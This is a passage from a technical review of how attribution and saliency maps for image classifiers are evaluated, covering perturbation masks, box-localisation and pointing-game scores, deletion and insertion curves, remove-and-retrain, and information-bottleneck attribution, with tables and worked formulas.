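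### Tests that do not need object boxes

Fong and Vedaldi optimized each mask to lower the class probability, so a drop in that probability was not an independent test of the mask. They therefore checked whether the probability still fell when they changed the mask and the replacement for the deleted region. They took masks learned with blur, blurred the masks further, and turned them into binary masks, which either keep or delete each pixel, at thresholds from 0 to 0.95. They applied these to 5,000 ImageNet images with each of the three replacements and measured GoogLeNet's probability for the class. It fell quickly as the threshold rose for all three.

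This is good evidence that the masks' effect doesn't depend on the finest artefacts, which are unlikely to survive the blurring and cutting. It's weaker evidence that the masks mark the right place. The deleted region grows with the threshold, so the probability must eventually fall for any map, and the plot doesn't compare the masks with another method or with random regions of equal size. Replacing part of an image with constant colour or noise can also confuse a classifier simply because the result looks strange.

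The next test has rivals and a more useful score. For each attribution map:

1. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.
2. Threshold it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and draw the tightest box around what remains each time.
3. Blur the image inside each box and run the classifier again.
4. Record the area of the smallest box that suppresses the class by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%.

If $B_h$ is the box at threshold $h$ and $s$ the required suppression, the score is

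$$A_s = \min\{\,|B_h| : \text{suppression}(B_h) \ge s\,\}$$

and smaller is better. The learned masks had the smallest average box at all four levels, ahead of the gradient, guided backpropagation, both versions of excitation backprop, Grad-CAM and occlusion.

This test doesn't require annotations of where the object is, which is an advantage over comparison with annotated boxes. A map that marks the rails gets full credit if blurring the rails destroys the "locomotive" prediction. The test still favours the learned masks, because they are the only maps compared that were optimised to find small regions whose blurring lowers the class score, and the test uses the same blur as the optimisation. Using the tightest box also penalises speckled maps, as in the localisation test.

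The percentages rest on a normalised probability, and its printed formula seems to contain a slip. With $p$ for the altered image, $p_0$ for the original and $p_b$ for the fully blurred image, the paper gives

$$p' = \frac{p - p_0}{p_0 - p_b}$$

An unaltered image has $p = p_0$ and so gets 0, while a fully blurred one has $p = p_b$ and gets −1. Yet the plotted values run from 0 to 1 and fall as more of the image disappears. The intended formula is almost certainly

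$$p' = \frac{p - p_b}{p_0 - p_b}$$

which runs from 1 down to 0. Fong and colleagues normalise in this way in 2019. Suppose the original probability is 0.9, the fully blurred one 0.1 and the partly blurred one 0.26. The corrected value is 0.2, or 80% suppression, while the printed formula gives −0.8. The two always differ by exactly 1, so the slip probably affects only the footnote and not the results. Even the correct version becomes unstable when $p_0$ and $p_b$ are close, as they are for an object that the classifier hardly recognises.

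Fong and Vedaldi had noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more to the classifier than their feet, and they also used the masks to test this. They took 3,558 ImageNet images from 76 animal classes in which annotators had marked the positions of visible eyes and feet, and averaged the mask over a 5-by-5-pixel window around each point. In all 76 classes the average was lower at the eyes, meaning the masks deleted them more strongly. The ratio of mask values at the feet to those at the eyes was 3.82 for tigers but only 1.07 for bison. Fong and Vedaldi report average ratios by animal group ranging from 4.03 for small mammals to 1.96 for amphibians and reptiles.

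The consistency is impressive, and faces very likely do matter to an ImageNet classifier, but the method may exaggerate the difference. The smoothness term favors one compact blob, and eyes sit close together on a compact head, while feet are spread out along the edge of the animal. Blurring equal patches over the eyes and the feet and comparing the drop in probability would have tested the hypothesis without relying on the masks.

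Another experiment better separates the classifier's behaviour from the object's position. Fong and Vedaldi added noise, too faint for people to notice, that made the classifier mislabel an image. The object stays where it was, so a method that merely finds objects should produce much the same map before and after. The learned masks changed visibly. A second network, trained on 4,000 maps to tell clean images from altered ones, reached 93.6% accuracy with the masks, far higher than with the other methods' maps. When Fong and Vedaldi applied the mask for the wrong label to the altered image, the classifier ranked the original label first again in 40.64% of 5,000 cases. The masks clearly depend on how the network responds, though the experiment doesn't show that they mark the right regions in ordinary images.

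### Box errors and pointing scores

Fong and Vedaldi then ran the two established tests. For localisation, they fitted a box to each map for about 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They tuned the threshold on separate images. The table gives the error under each of the three thresholding rules, and its last row comes from their supplement.

| Method | By value (%) | By share of energy (%) | By multiple of the mean (%) |
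|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| Learned mask, top five classes | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Learned mask, one class | 48.4 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Fong and Vedaldi also took the error figures for the feedback network, CAM, contrastive excitation backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation from earlier papers, each under only one rule. The learned mask ranks in the middle of the methods compared. Its error hardly changes with the rule, while that of guided backpropagation varies by more than eight points.

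The two bottom rows matter more than the ranking. The main paper's figures, 44.0%, 43.1% and 43.2%, come from masks adjusted to cover more of the object, not from the ordinary masks that explain a single class. For the adjusted masks, Fong and Vedaldi minimised the combined probability of the network's five most likely classes, raised $\lambda_1$ tenfold and lowered $\beta$ to 2, which reduces the penalty on sharp edges. The ordinary masks did three to four points worse. At 46.0%, the ordinary mask is about level with the fixed central box that Dabkowski and Gal tried, which has an error of 46.3% and uses no classifier. Grad-CAM and occlusion are worse than that box under every rule.

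Using five classes instead of one improved the localisation score but also made the mask less specific to the class in question. The network classified only 8% of the "sunglasses" validation images correctly, but the one-class masks still marked the glasses in most of them. The five-class masks showed what Fong and Vedaldi said had "distracted" the network. In an image of a picket fence, the five-class mask marked the grass.

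Fong and Vedaldi ran the pointing game on 20,721 COCO images, about half of the validation set, and used Zhang and colleagues' definition of difficult images.

| Method | All images (%) | Difficult images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 27.93 | 17.86 |
| Guided backpropagation | 32.68 | 26.16 |
| Gradient | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Learned mask, top-five settings | 37.49 | 30.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 30.59 |
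| Excitation backprop | 41.78 | 32.73 |
| Occlusion, circles of varying size | 42.31 | 33.87 |
| Occlusion, plain squares | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Occlusion, blurred circles | 45.41 | 37.45 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 50.95 | 41.99 |

The learned mask beats the centre by almost ten points but beats the gradient by only one. Fong and Vedaldi note that it also beats Grad-CAM on difficult images, but the margin of 0.05 points is too small to rank the two methods. These figures are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who got 42.6% for the gradient, because Fong and Vedaldi first resized every image to a 224-pixel square.

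Fong and Vedaldi report that the default one-class mask scores 36.40% on all images and 28.21% on difficult ones, which are exactly the gradient's figures in the main table. Two methods are unlikely to tie to four digits on both sets of images, so one pair of figures is probably a copying error.

Many masks have no single highest point, because their values reach the maximum across a whole region. Fong and Vedaldi took the average position of the tied points. If the region is crescent-shaped, this average can lie outside it, so a mask may count as a miss even though all its top pixels are on the object.

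### The spoon and the jar

Fong and Vedaldi had written beforehand that they "do not expect it to be particularly competitive" on either test, because the deletion game is meant to find a minimal part of the object or a spurious correlation. This is a good argument about the box test. Their masks cover the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a pickup truck. If those are the parts the classifier needs, enlarging the masks to fill the annotated boxes would improve their localisation but make them worse solutions to the deletion game.

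The argument is less convincing for pointing. A mask on the dog's face should score a hit, since the face is part of the dog, so the poor result must have another cause. The occlusion rows suggest that the cause is the mask optimisation. Occlusion also measures the effect of deletion, but it slides a patch over 784 positions instead of optimising a mask, and it scores seven points higher. Fong and Vedaldi conclude, probably rightly, that the principle is sound but their implementation works poorly, especially with very small objects, for which the sparsity and smoothness terms prevent a well-formed mask. However, one of the variants makes the principle look better than it should, because Fong and Vedaldi chose its circle sizes and vertical positions to match the annotated objects in 8,000 COCO training images.

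Sometimes the classifier relies on something other than the object. The best example in the paper is a photograph of the class "chocolate sauce", with a jar of sauce and a spoon on a plate. The learned mask marks the spoon. A box test would count this as a mistake, so Fong and Vedaldi checked the mask by editing the photograph. Blurring a box over the jar lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" from 0.610 to 0.351, while blurring one over the spoon lowered it to 0.015. They looked through some of ImageNet's chocolate-sauce images and found more spoons than jars, which would explain how the network learned the association.

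If an annotator had drawn the box around the jar alone, a map of the spoon would count as a miss and a map of the jar as a hit, although the spoon affects this classifier's output far more. This is the same problem as with the locomotive and rails, but here an experiment can decide it. The pickup truck example shows a similar mismatch in the other direction. Contrastive excitation backprop had marked the rear bumper, which is part of the truck, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "pickup" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask reduced it to 0.018.

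This evidence comes from two photographs that Fong and Vedaldi chose, and blurring is only one way to remove a spoon. The examples show that a localisation score can favour the less faithful map, but not that this happens often. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fong (2020) later made the stronger claim that object localisation is an insufficient measure of attribution quality, giving the example of a classifier that recognises dumbbells by the arms holding them. Fong thinks deletion tests account properly for fidelity, but concedes that they can favour methods built on the same principle. The same objection applies to the 2017 smallest-box test.

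### What later papers took over

The most influential part of the work was the idea of testing a map by restricting what the classifier may see. Dabkowski and Gal, who developed their method in parallel, made a version that avoids mask artefacts by cropping. They draw the tightest rectangle around everything the map marks, enlarge that crop to the network's input size and classify it. If the crop covers a share $a$ of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability $p$, the score is

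$$s(a, p) = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$$

and lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, while the whole image with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11. On ImageNet with GoogLeNet, the central half-image box averaged 0.645, the gradient 0.451 and excitation backprop 0.415. Their own method, a network trained to output a mask in a single pass, averaged 0.318.

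The annotated boxes did best, at 0.284. This supports the assumption behind localisation scores that, at least on average, the classifier does well when it is given only the object and whatever else is in the box. An average over the whole dataset can still hide many cases like the spoon. Enlarging the crop also makes the object bigger, which may help the classifier for reasons unrelated to the missing background.

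Wagner and colleagues used both the deletion and preservation games to produce explanations, while *REVEX* (2024) uses them to evaluate explanations of video classifiers. It averages over the whole removal curve, which avoids having to choose fixed suppression levels as the 2017 test did. Mask optimisation is also still in use. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) follows the preservation game by searching for a compact soft mask that keeps a vision model's chosen output nearly unchanged when the hidden regions are replaced with material from two automatically generated images.

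Later papers also reused the box and pointing comparisons, despite the disclaimer that came with them. Dabkowski and Gal reprinted the box errors to compare with their own 36.9%. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* reports pointing-game results for eight methods and the centre baseline, on two datasets and two networks, and notes that the 2017 masks had not been competitive at the game.

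## 2017 to 2019: masks of fixed area and scores based on removing pixels

The objective behind the 2017 masks adds up class probability, mask size and smoothness, with a weight on each of the last two. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that these quantities have no common unit. Suppose one choice of weights yields a mask that deletes 8% of the image and leaves a class probability of 0.05, while another yields a mask that deletes 12% and leaves 0.01. Which mask is better depends on the weights. They therefore fixed the area in advance. In the same period, other researchers were developing scores that need only the classifier's output, not boxes. The main difficulty with these scores was that an image with parts removed is unlike the classifier's training data.

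### The best mask of a given size

An extremal perturbation is the mask with the greatest effect on the output among all masks of a given area. In its preservation version,

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|} \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

Here $a$ is the share of the image to keep, $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks, and $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. $\Phi$ is the class score before the softmax, not the probability. Repeating the search for several areas gives the smallest one that is enough:

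$$a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a \otimes x) \ge \Phi_0\}$$

The threshold $\Phi_0$ is the score of the unaltered image. By definition, no smaller mask reaches it, so this one mask also describes how the classifier responds to all smaller ones. This holds only if each search found the best mask, which gradient-based optimisation can't guarantee. The result is also coarse, because the default areas were 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image.

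To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. For a four-pixel mask with values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 and a target area of one half, the sorted list is (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The penalty is the sum of squared differences, 0.22. The penalty also pushes the values towards 0 or 1. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi give it such a large weight that the mask has to meet the target almost exactly, so the precise weight matters little.

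Smoothness no longer needs a term in the objective either. An ordinary blur would turn an isolated 1 into a low bump, and the mask would then keep nothing completely. Instead, each pixel takes the largest value in its neighbourhood after a discount for distance:

$$m(u) = \max_v k(u - v)\,\bar m(v), \qquad k(0) = 1$$

Wherever the underlying mask $\bar m$ is 1, the resulting mask is also 1, and it can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel $k$ does. The implementation uses a softened maximum, which is easier to optimise. The search also starts with the whole image preserved, so it lacks the advantage on centred objects that the 2017 method gets from starting with a disc at the centre.

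For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping the best 15% of the image gives a higher class score than the whole photograph, and deleting about 20% lowers the score as much as blurring the whole image. Larger masks usually give higher scores. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards $a^*$. But if this test used the six default areas, any image with an $a^*$ of 5% or 10% passed automatically, because it had at most one smaller area to check.

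*Extremal Contours* (2025) describes a related method that optimises a smooth closed outline. The method normally adjusts the weight on area automatically, but it can also target a fixed area and trace how the classifier's response changes with mask size.

### Turning masks into a map with a peak

A mask of zeros and ones has no single highest point, so the pointing game can't score it directly. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi therefore computed four masks per class, covering 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image for PASCAL VOC. For COCO, where objects are smaller, they used 1.8%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%. They added the four masks and blurred the sum with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side. Before the blur, a pixel in all four masks has a value of 4, and a pixel in only the largest has a value of 1. The blur leaves the middle of a compact region with higher values than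 its edge.

The comparison includes *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which multiplies the image by each of thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability for the masked image. The table gives accuracy in percent, for all images before the slash and for difficult images after it.

| Method | VGG16, VOC07 | VGG16, COCO | ResNet-50, VOC07 | ResNet-50, COCO |
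|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| Gradient | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 |
| RISE | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 54.7 / 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 |

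Extremal perturbations rank first only on VOC07 with VGG16, but they do much better than the 2017 masks, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi call "not competitive" in this benchmark. They base this on the older paper's results with GoogLeNet, so the two sets of figures can be compared only roughly, through contrastive excitation backprop, which appears in both. On COCO, the 2017 mask scored 13.5 points below it, while the new masks score 1.8 points above it with VGG16 and 2.0 below it with ResNet-50. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from fixing the area, because adding four masks and blurring the sum may also help.

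Small gaps between methods in the table mean little, because the same method's score can differ by several points between papers. Deconvolution with VGG16, for example, scores 67.5% on VOC07 in this reimplementation but 75.5% in the table of Petsiuk and colleagues, who copied that number from earlier work.

### The crop score

The crop score of Dabkowski and Gal also combines size and class probability, but at a fixed rate that applies to every method. The score is $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$, where $a$ is the crop's area as a fraction of the image and $p$ is the class probability, and lower values are better. Halving $a$ lowers the score as much as doubling $p$ does, until the crop falls below 5% of the image.

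Suppose a map marks a whole dog, the crop covers 40% of the image and the classifier gives the crop a probability of 0.9. The score is then −0.81. A map of the face alone, with a 10% crop and a probability of 0.6, scores −1.79. Lower is better, so the face map would score better at any probability above 0.225. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) criticises this preference and proposes measuring the share of attribution inside the annotated box instead. That makes sense if the map is supposed to cover the object, but preferring the face is correct if the map is supposed to show what is enough for the classifier.

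Area can dominate the score. With GoogLeNet, the whole image scores 1.366 on average and a central box covering half the image scores 0.645. Halving the area accounts for 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) of the 0.721 difference, and the classifier's confidence barely changes.

Cropping avoids mask artefacts, but Dabkowski and Gal stretch every crop to the input size regardless of its proportions, so a long, thin object is badly distorted.

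### Removing the most relevant regions first

Scores that use only the classifier's response to missing pixels go back to Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They objected to treating an attribution map as an object mask. For example, the evidence a classifier needs to distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8 includes the empty space on the left where an 8 has strokes, which a perfect mask of the ink would leave out.

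Their procedure divides the image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and ranks them by attribution. Starting with the most relevant region, it replaces the pixels with random values, one region after another, and records the class score $f$ after each step. After $L$ steps, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

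$x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. If three replacements take the score from 10 to 6, 4 and 3, the AOPC is (0 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.25. If replacing the same regions in another order gives scores of 9, 7 and 3, the AOPC is 2.75. A higher value is better, because the map should rank first the regions whose removal lowers the score most.

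Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions of each image, or 15.7% of its area, with random values, and repeated this ten times with new values. On 5,040 images from each of the three datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation scored highest and deconvolution came second. On one dataset of scenes, the gradient did worse than a random order. The classifier was trained on a different collection of scenes, and Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are unreliable for images unlike the training data. Their test has the same problem, since photographs with squares of random noise are also unlike the training data.

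The score also depends on the network. In a small experiment, AOPC rose as a classifier's accuracy improved during training, so scores for maps from different networks aren't comparable. Schulz and colleagues later removed regions twice, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues also objected to scoring maps against object boxes, since a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road. They proposed two scores based on removal curves:

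- **Deletion:** set pixels to zero in order of attribution, highest first, and plot the class probability against the share of pixels removed. A smaller area under the curve is better.
- **Insertion:** start with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in the same order. A larger area is better.

If the probability is 0.9 at the start and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels are removed, the deletion score is about 0.21.

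The insertion score restores pixels to a blurred image rather than a blank canvas, where a classifier might label an oval patch a balloon. Blurring makes such sharp outlines less of a problem. The deletion score blacks pixels out, because a good classifier can infer the detail lost in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but they address only some of the artefacts, and deletion still leaves black patches in the image.

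On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE had the best scores, 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. Grad-CAM had 0.123 and 0.677, and occlusion with a sliding square had 0.142 and 0.662. The test resembles RISE's own method, which also darkens regions to zero, using random masks. The table has no random pixel order as a baseline, so it doesn't show how an uninformative map would score. ImageNet's validation images have object boxes, although Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that its classification data has no object annotations and that only automatic scores were therefore possible.

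*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion's early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it. It also reports that deletion gives better scores to sharply concentrated maps and insertion to more spread-out ones. A method's rank may therefore reflect the shape of its maps as much as their faithfulness.

### Removing pixels and retraining

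Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tackled the unfamiliar images directly. When a classifier fails on an image with missing pixels, the pixels may have been important, or the classifier may simply never have seen such an image. They separated the two explanations by training new classifiers on altered images, a test they call remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

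1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better map.

They trained five networks for each combination of method and percentage and averaged the results.

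Retraining greatly reduces the loss of accuracy caused by removing pixels at random. ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.68% on intact ImageNet images. Its accuracy falls to 0.5% when a random 90% of pixels are missing, but a network trained on such images reaches 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the images looked unfamiliar to the network, rather than because information was lost. This is strong evidence that a drop in a removal curve does not directly measure importance.

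The table gives accuracy after retraining on ImageNet. The Sobel filter marks edges without using the classifier. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

| Ranking of pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
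| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, gradient | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

Guided backpropagation beats random at 10% on each of Hooker and colleagues' three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points, so their conclusion that the three basic methods do worse than random at every percentage on all three datasets is slightly too strong. Some of the poor results come from post-processing. Ranking by signed values puts pixels with strongly negative values last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random.

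Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration illustrates the problem. They built data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative ones. They took this as proof that retraining exposes a bad ranking.

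But all 16 features also contained the same strong noise. A linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it, so the original model probably relied on them. Retraining then correctly shows which features carry information about the label, but it doesn't show which features the original model used, which is what faithfulness concerns.

Redundancy can also hide a region's importance. If a photograph contains several seals, removing one may not affect a retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on that seal. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the evidence is gone, so they test removing several different percentages of the pixels.

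*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue to the class. If a map marks a bird exactly, for instance, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that post-processing a map can often improve its score without adding any information about the model, and traced this to a bias toward blurry maps. Sarpong and Commey still rate retraining among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, though it takes so much computation that it has mostly been confined to small experiments.

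## 2020: Schulz et al. restrict information flow and count top-ranked pixels in the box

Schulz and colleagues changed neither the image nor the network's weights, whereas Hooker and colleagues altered the images and retrained the network. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), adds noise to the output of one layer and searches for the least information that the later layers need to recognise the class. The resulting map shows how many bits of information each location passes on. Schulz and colleagues also introduced the rank-in-box score, which selects as many of the highest-scored pixels as there are pixels in the annotated box and counts how many fall inside it.

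### Mixing features with noise

A convolutional layer turns an image into a grid of positions, with one value per channel at each position. Schulz and colleagues added their noise partway through each network, after the layer conv3_4 in ResNet-50 and conv4_1 in VGG-16. For a 224-by-224 image, both layers produce 28 by 28 positions with 512 channels, or 401,408 values. If $R$ is one of these values, the bottleneck replaces it with

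$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that value over many images, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the value passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise remains. If $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $R = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, then $Z$ has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

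Noise with the usual mean and variance should disturb the later layers less than zeros would. It isn't a natural input, though, because its values vary independently, while the features of a real image vary together. Schulz and colleagues also acknowledge that $Z$ generally doesn't have the same mean and variance as $R$. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5, for example, $Z$ has half the variance of $R$.

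The method computes a map as follows:

1. Estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for each feature from a set of images.
2. Set $\lambda$ to about 0.993 everywhere, so that almost the whole signal gets through.
3. Run ten copies of the image through the network, each with different noise.
4. Adjust the $\lambda$ values to lower $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta \mathcal{L}_I$. The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the negative logarithm of the class probability, and $\mathcal{L}_I$ is an upper bound on the information that gets through.
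5. Do steps 3 and 4 ten times, which makes 100 runs in all.
6. Add up the information over the 512 channels at each position, and enlarge the 28-by-28 result to the size of the image by interpolation.

This is close to Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, with information in place of mask area. It also needs a safeguard against artefacts. Because some layers skip part of their input, an unrestricted search produces a grid pattern. Schulz and colleagues therefore blur the $\lambda$ values slightly during the search.

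The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes information. Because $\mathcal{L}_I$ sums $k$ values, where $k$ is in the hundreds of thousands, Schulz et al. state $\beta$ as a multiple of $1/k$. At $\beta = 10/k$, the objective is the classification loss plus ten times the average information per value. In one ResNet-50 example, the probability of the correct class was 0.97 at $1/k$, 0.95 at $10/k$ and 0.65 at $100/k$. At $1000/k$, noise had replaced everything, so the probability was zero and the map was uniform.

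### How many bits one value passes

The information that $Z$ carries about $R$ is their mutual information:

$$I[R,Z] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{KL}[P(Z|R)\,\|\,P(Z)]\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero only when they are identical. $P(Z|R)$ is the distribution of $Z$ once $R$ is known, and $P(Z)$ is its distribution over all images. If knowing $R$ does not change the distribution of $Z$, then $Z$ carries no information about $R$.

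Computing $P(Z)$ exactly would require an integral over all possible feature maps. Schulz and colleagues substitute a normal distribution $Q(Z)$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and treat all the values as independent. The result is the bound in the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{KL}[P(Z|R)\,\|\,Q(Z)]\big] = I[R,Z] + D_{KL}[P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)]$$

The last term can't be negative, so $\mathcal{L}_I$ may overestimate the information but never underestimates it.

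For a single value, the bound has a simple formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, give the KL divergence between two normal distributions. If the first has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the second has mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$, it is

$$D_{KL} = \ln\frac{S}{s} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{s^2 + (m - M)^2}{S^2} - 1\right]$$

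Once $R$ is fixed, the only randomness in $Z$ comes from the noise. $Z$ then has mean $\lambda R + (1-\lambda)\mu$ and standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\sigma$, while $Q$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Writing $t = (R - \mu)/\sigma$ for the number of standard deviations between $R$ and its mean gives

$$D_{KL} = -\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 t^2 - 1\big]$$

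For $t = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is $0.693 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 + 1 - 1) = 0.818$ nats, or 1.18 bits (dividing by $\ln 2$). At $\lambda = 0$ both terms are zero, so no information about the value passes through, however unusual it is.

| $\lambda$ | Bits passed if $R$ is at its mean | Bits passed if $R$ is two standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
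| 0.993 | 6.50 | 9.35 |

A value equal to its mean still passes information, because with less noise one can tell that the value is average. The number of bits grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

These bits measure information about the feature map, not evidence for the class. Schulz and colleagues report an average of 0.098 bits per value on ResNet-50 at $\beta = 10/k$. That is more than 39,000 bits over 401,408 values, whereas naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10. The average also depends on $\beta$. It is 0.248 bits at $\beta = 1/k$ and 0.019 at $100/k$, a thirteenfold difference for the same network. Schulz and colleagues present the unit as an absolute frame of reference for comparing models and images, but such comparisons make sense only with the same $\beta$ and comparable layers.

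The published scale may also be off. With every $\lambda$ at its starting value of 0.993, the formula gives an average of 5.0 nats per value, because $t^2$ averages 1 over the images. The reported starting figure is half that, 2.500, which a program would produce if it used $1-\lambda$ instead of $(1-\lambda)^2$ as the noise variance. Such an error would matter more for the claim about absolute bits than for the box score, which depends only on the order of the pixels.

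### A search for each image or a trained network

Schulz and colleagues call the procedure above, which runs a new search for every image, the Per-Sample Bottleneck. They also built a Readout Bottleneck, in which a small second network predicts the $\lambda$ values. The image first goes through the classifier without noise. The second network collects the outputs of five layers, resizes them to a common grid and combines them. The image then goes through the classifier again with the predicted noise. They trained the second network on the whole ImageNet training set, after which each map needs one prediction instead of a search.

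The per-image search at $\beta = 10/k$ raises ResNet-50's accuracy on the test images from 76.0% to 98.4%, while the readout version lowers it to 66.0%. The search can raise accuracy because its objective contains the correct class. It removes features that favour other classes, which Schulz and colleagues call negative evidence.

For at least 22% of the images, the noise turned a wrong answer into the right one. A map for such an image shows what the network could have used to reach the correct label, not why it gave the answer it did. The readout network avoids this problem because it receives no target class, but for the same reason it can't produce separate maps for a horse and its rider. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-image version because it scores better and needs only the means and variances.

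### What zero bits guarantees

Because the bound never underestimates information, if it is zero at some location, no information gets through there and the network reached its prediction from the other locations. Schulz and colleagues can thus guarantee that the network does not need that location's information for the prediction.

The guarantee applies only to the network with the noise in place. Schulz et al. write, "Information from this area might still be used when no noise is added." If the map gives zero bits to the locomotive's engine and many to the rails, the rails are enough for the classification. The unrestricted network may still rely on the engine, or on both, because the search keeps whichever evidence requires less information. Schulz et al. begin by objecting that existing methods can't guarantee that the network ignores a low-scored locomotive, but their own method can't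 guarantee this either. They also warn that the search may discard some objects if an image shows several of the same class, and that the map varies slightly from run to run because the noise is random.

No location has exactly zero bits, because the method computes $\lambda$ with a sigmoid function, which approaches zero without reaching it. The paper's abstract extends the guarantee to regions scored "close to zero", but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds because small amounts of information add up across channels. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a value one standard deviation from its mean passes only 0.022 bits, but 512 such channels pass 11 bits, which could in principle be enough to identify one of 1,000 classes. Spread over the 64 pixels that each position represents, the total is 0.18 bits per pixel, which would look almost blank on a scale that runs to 3.

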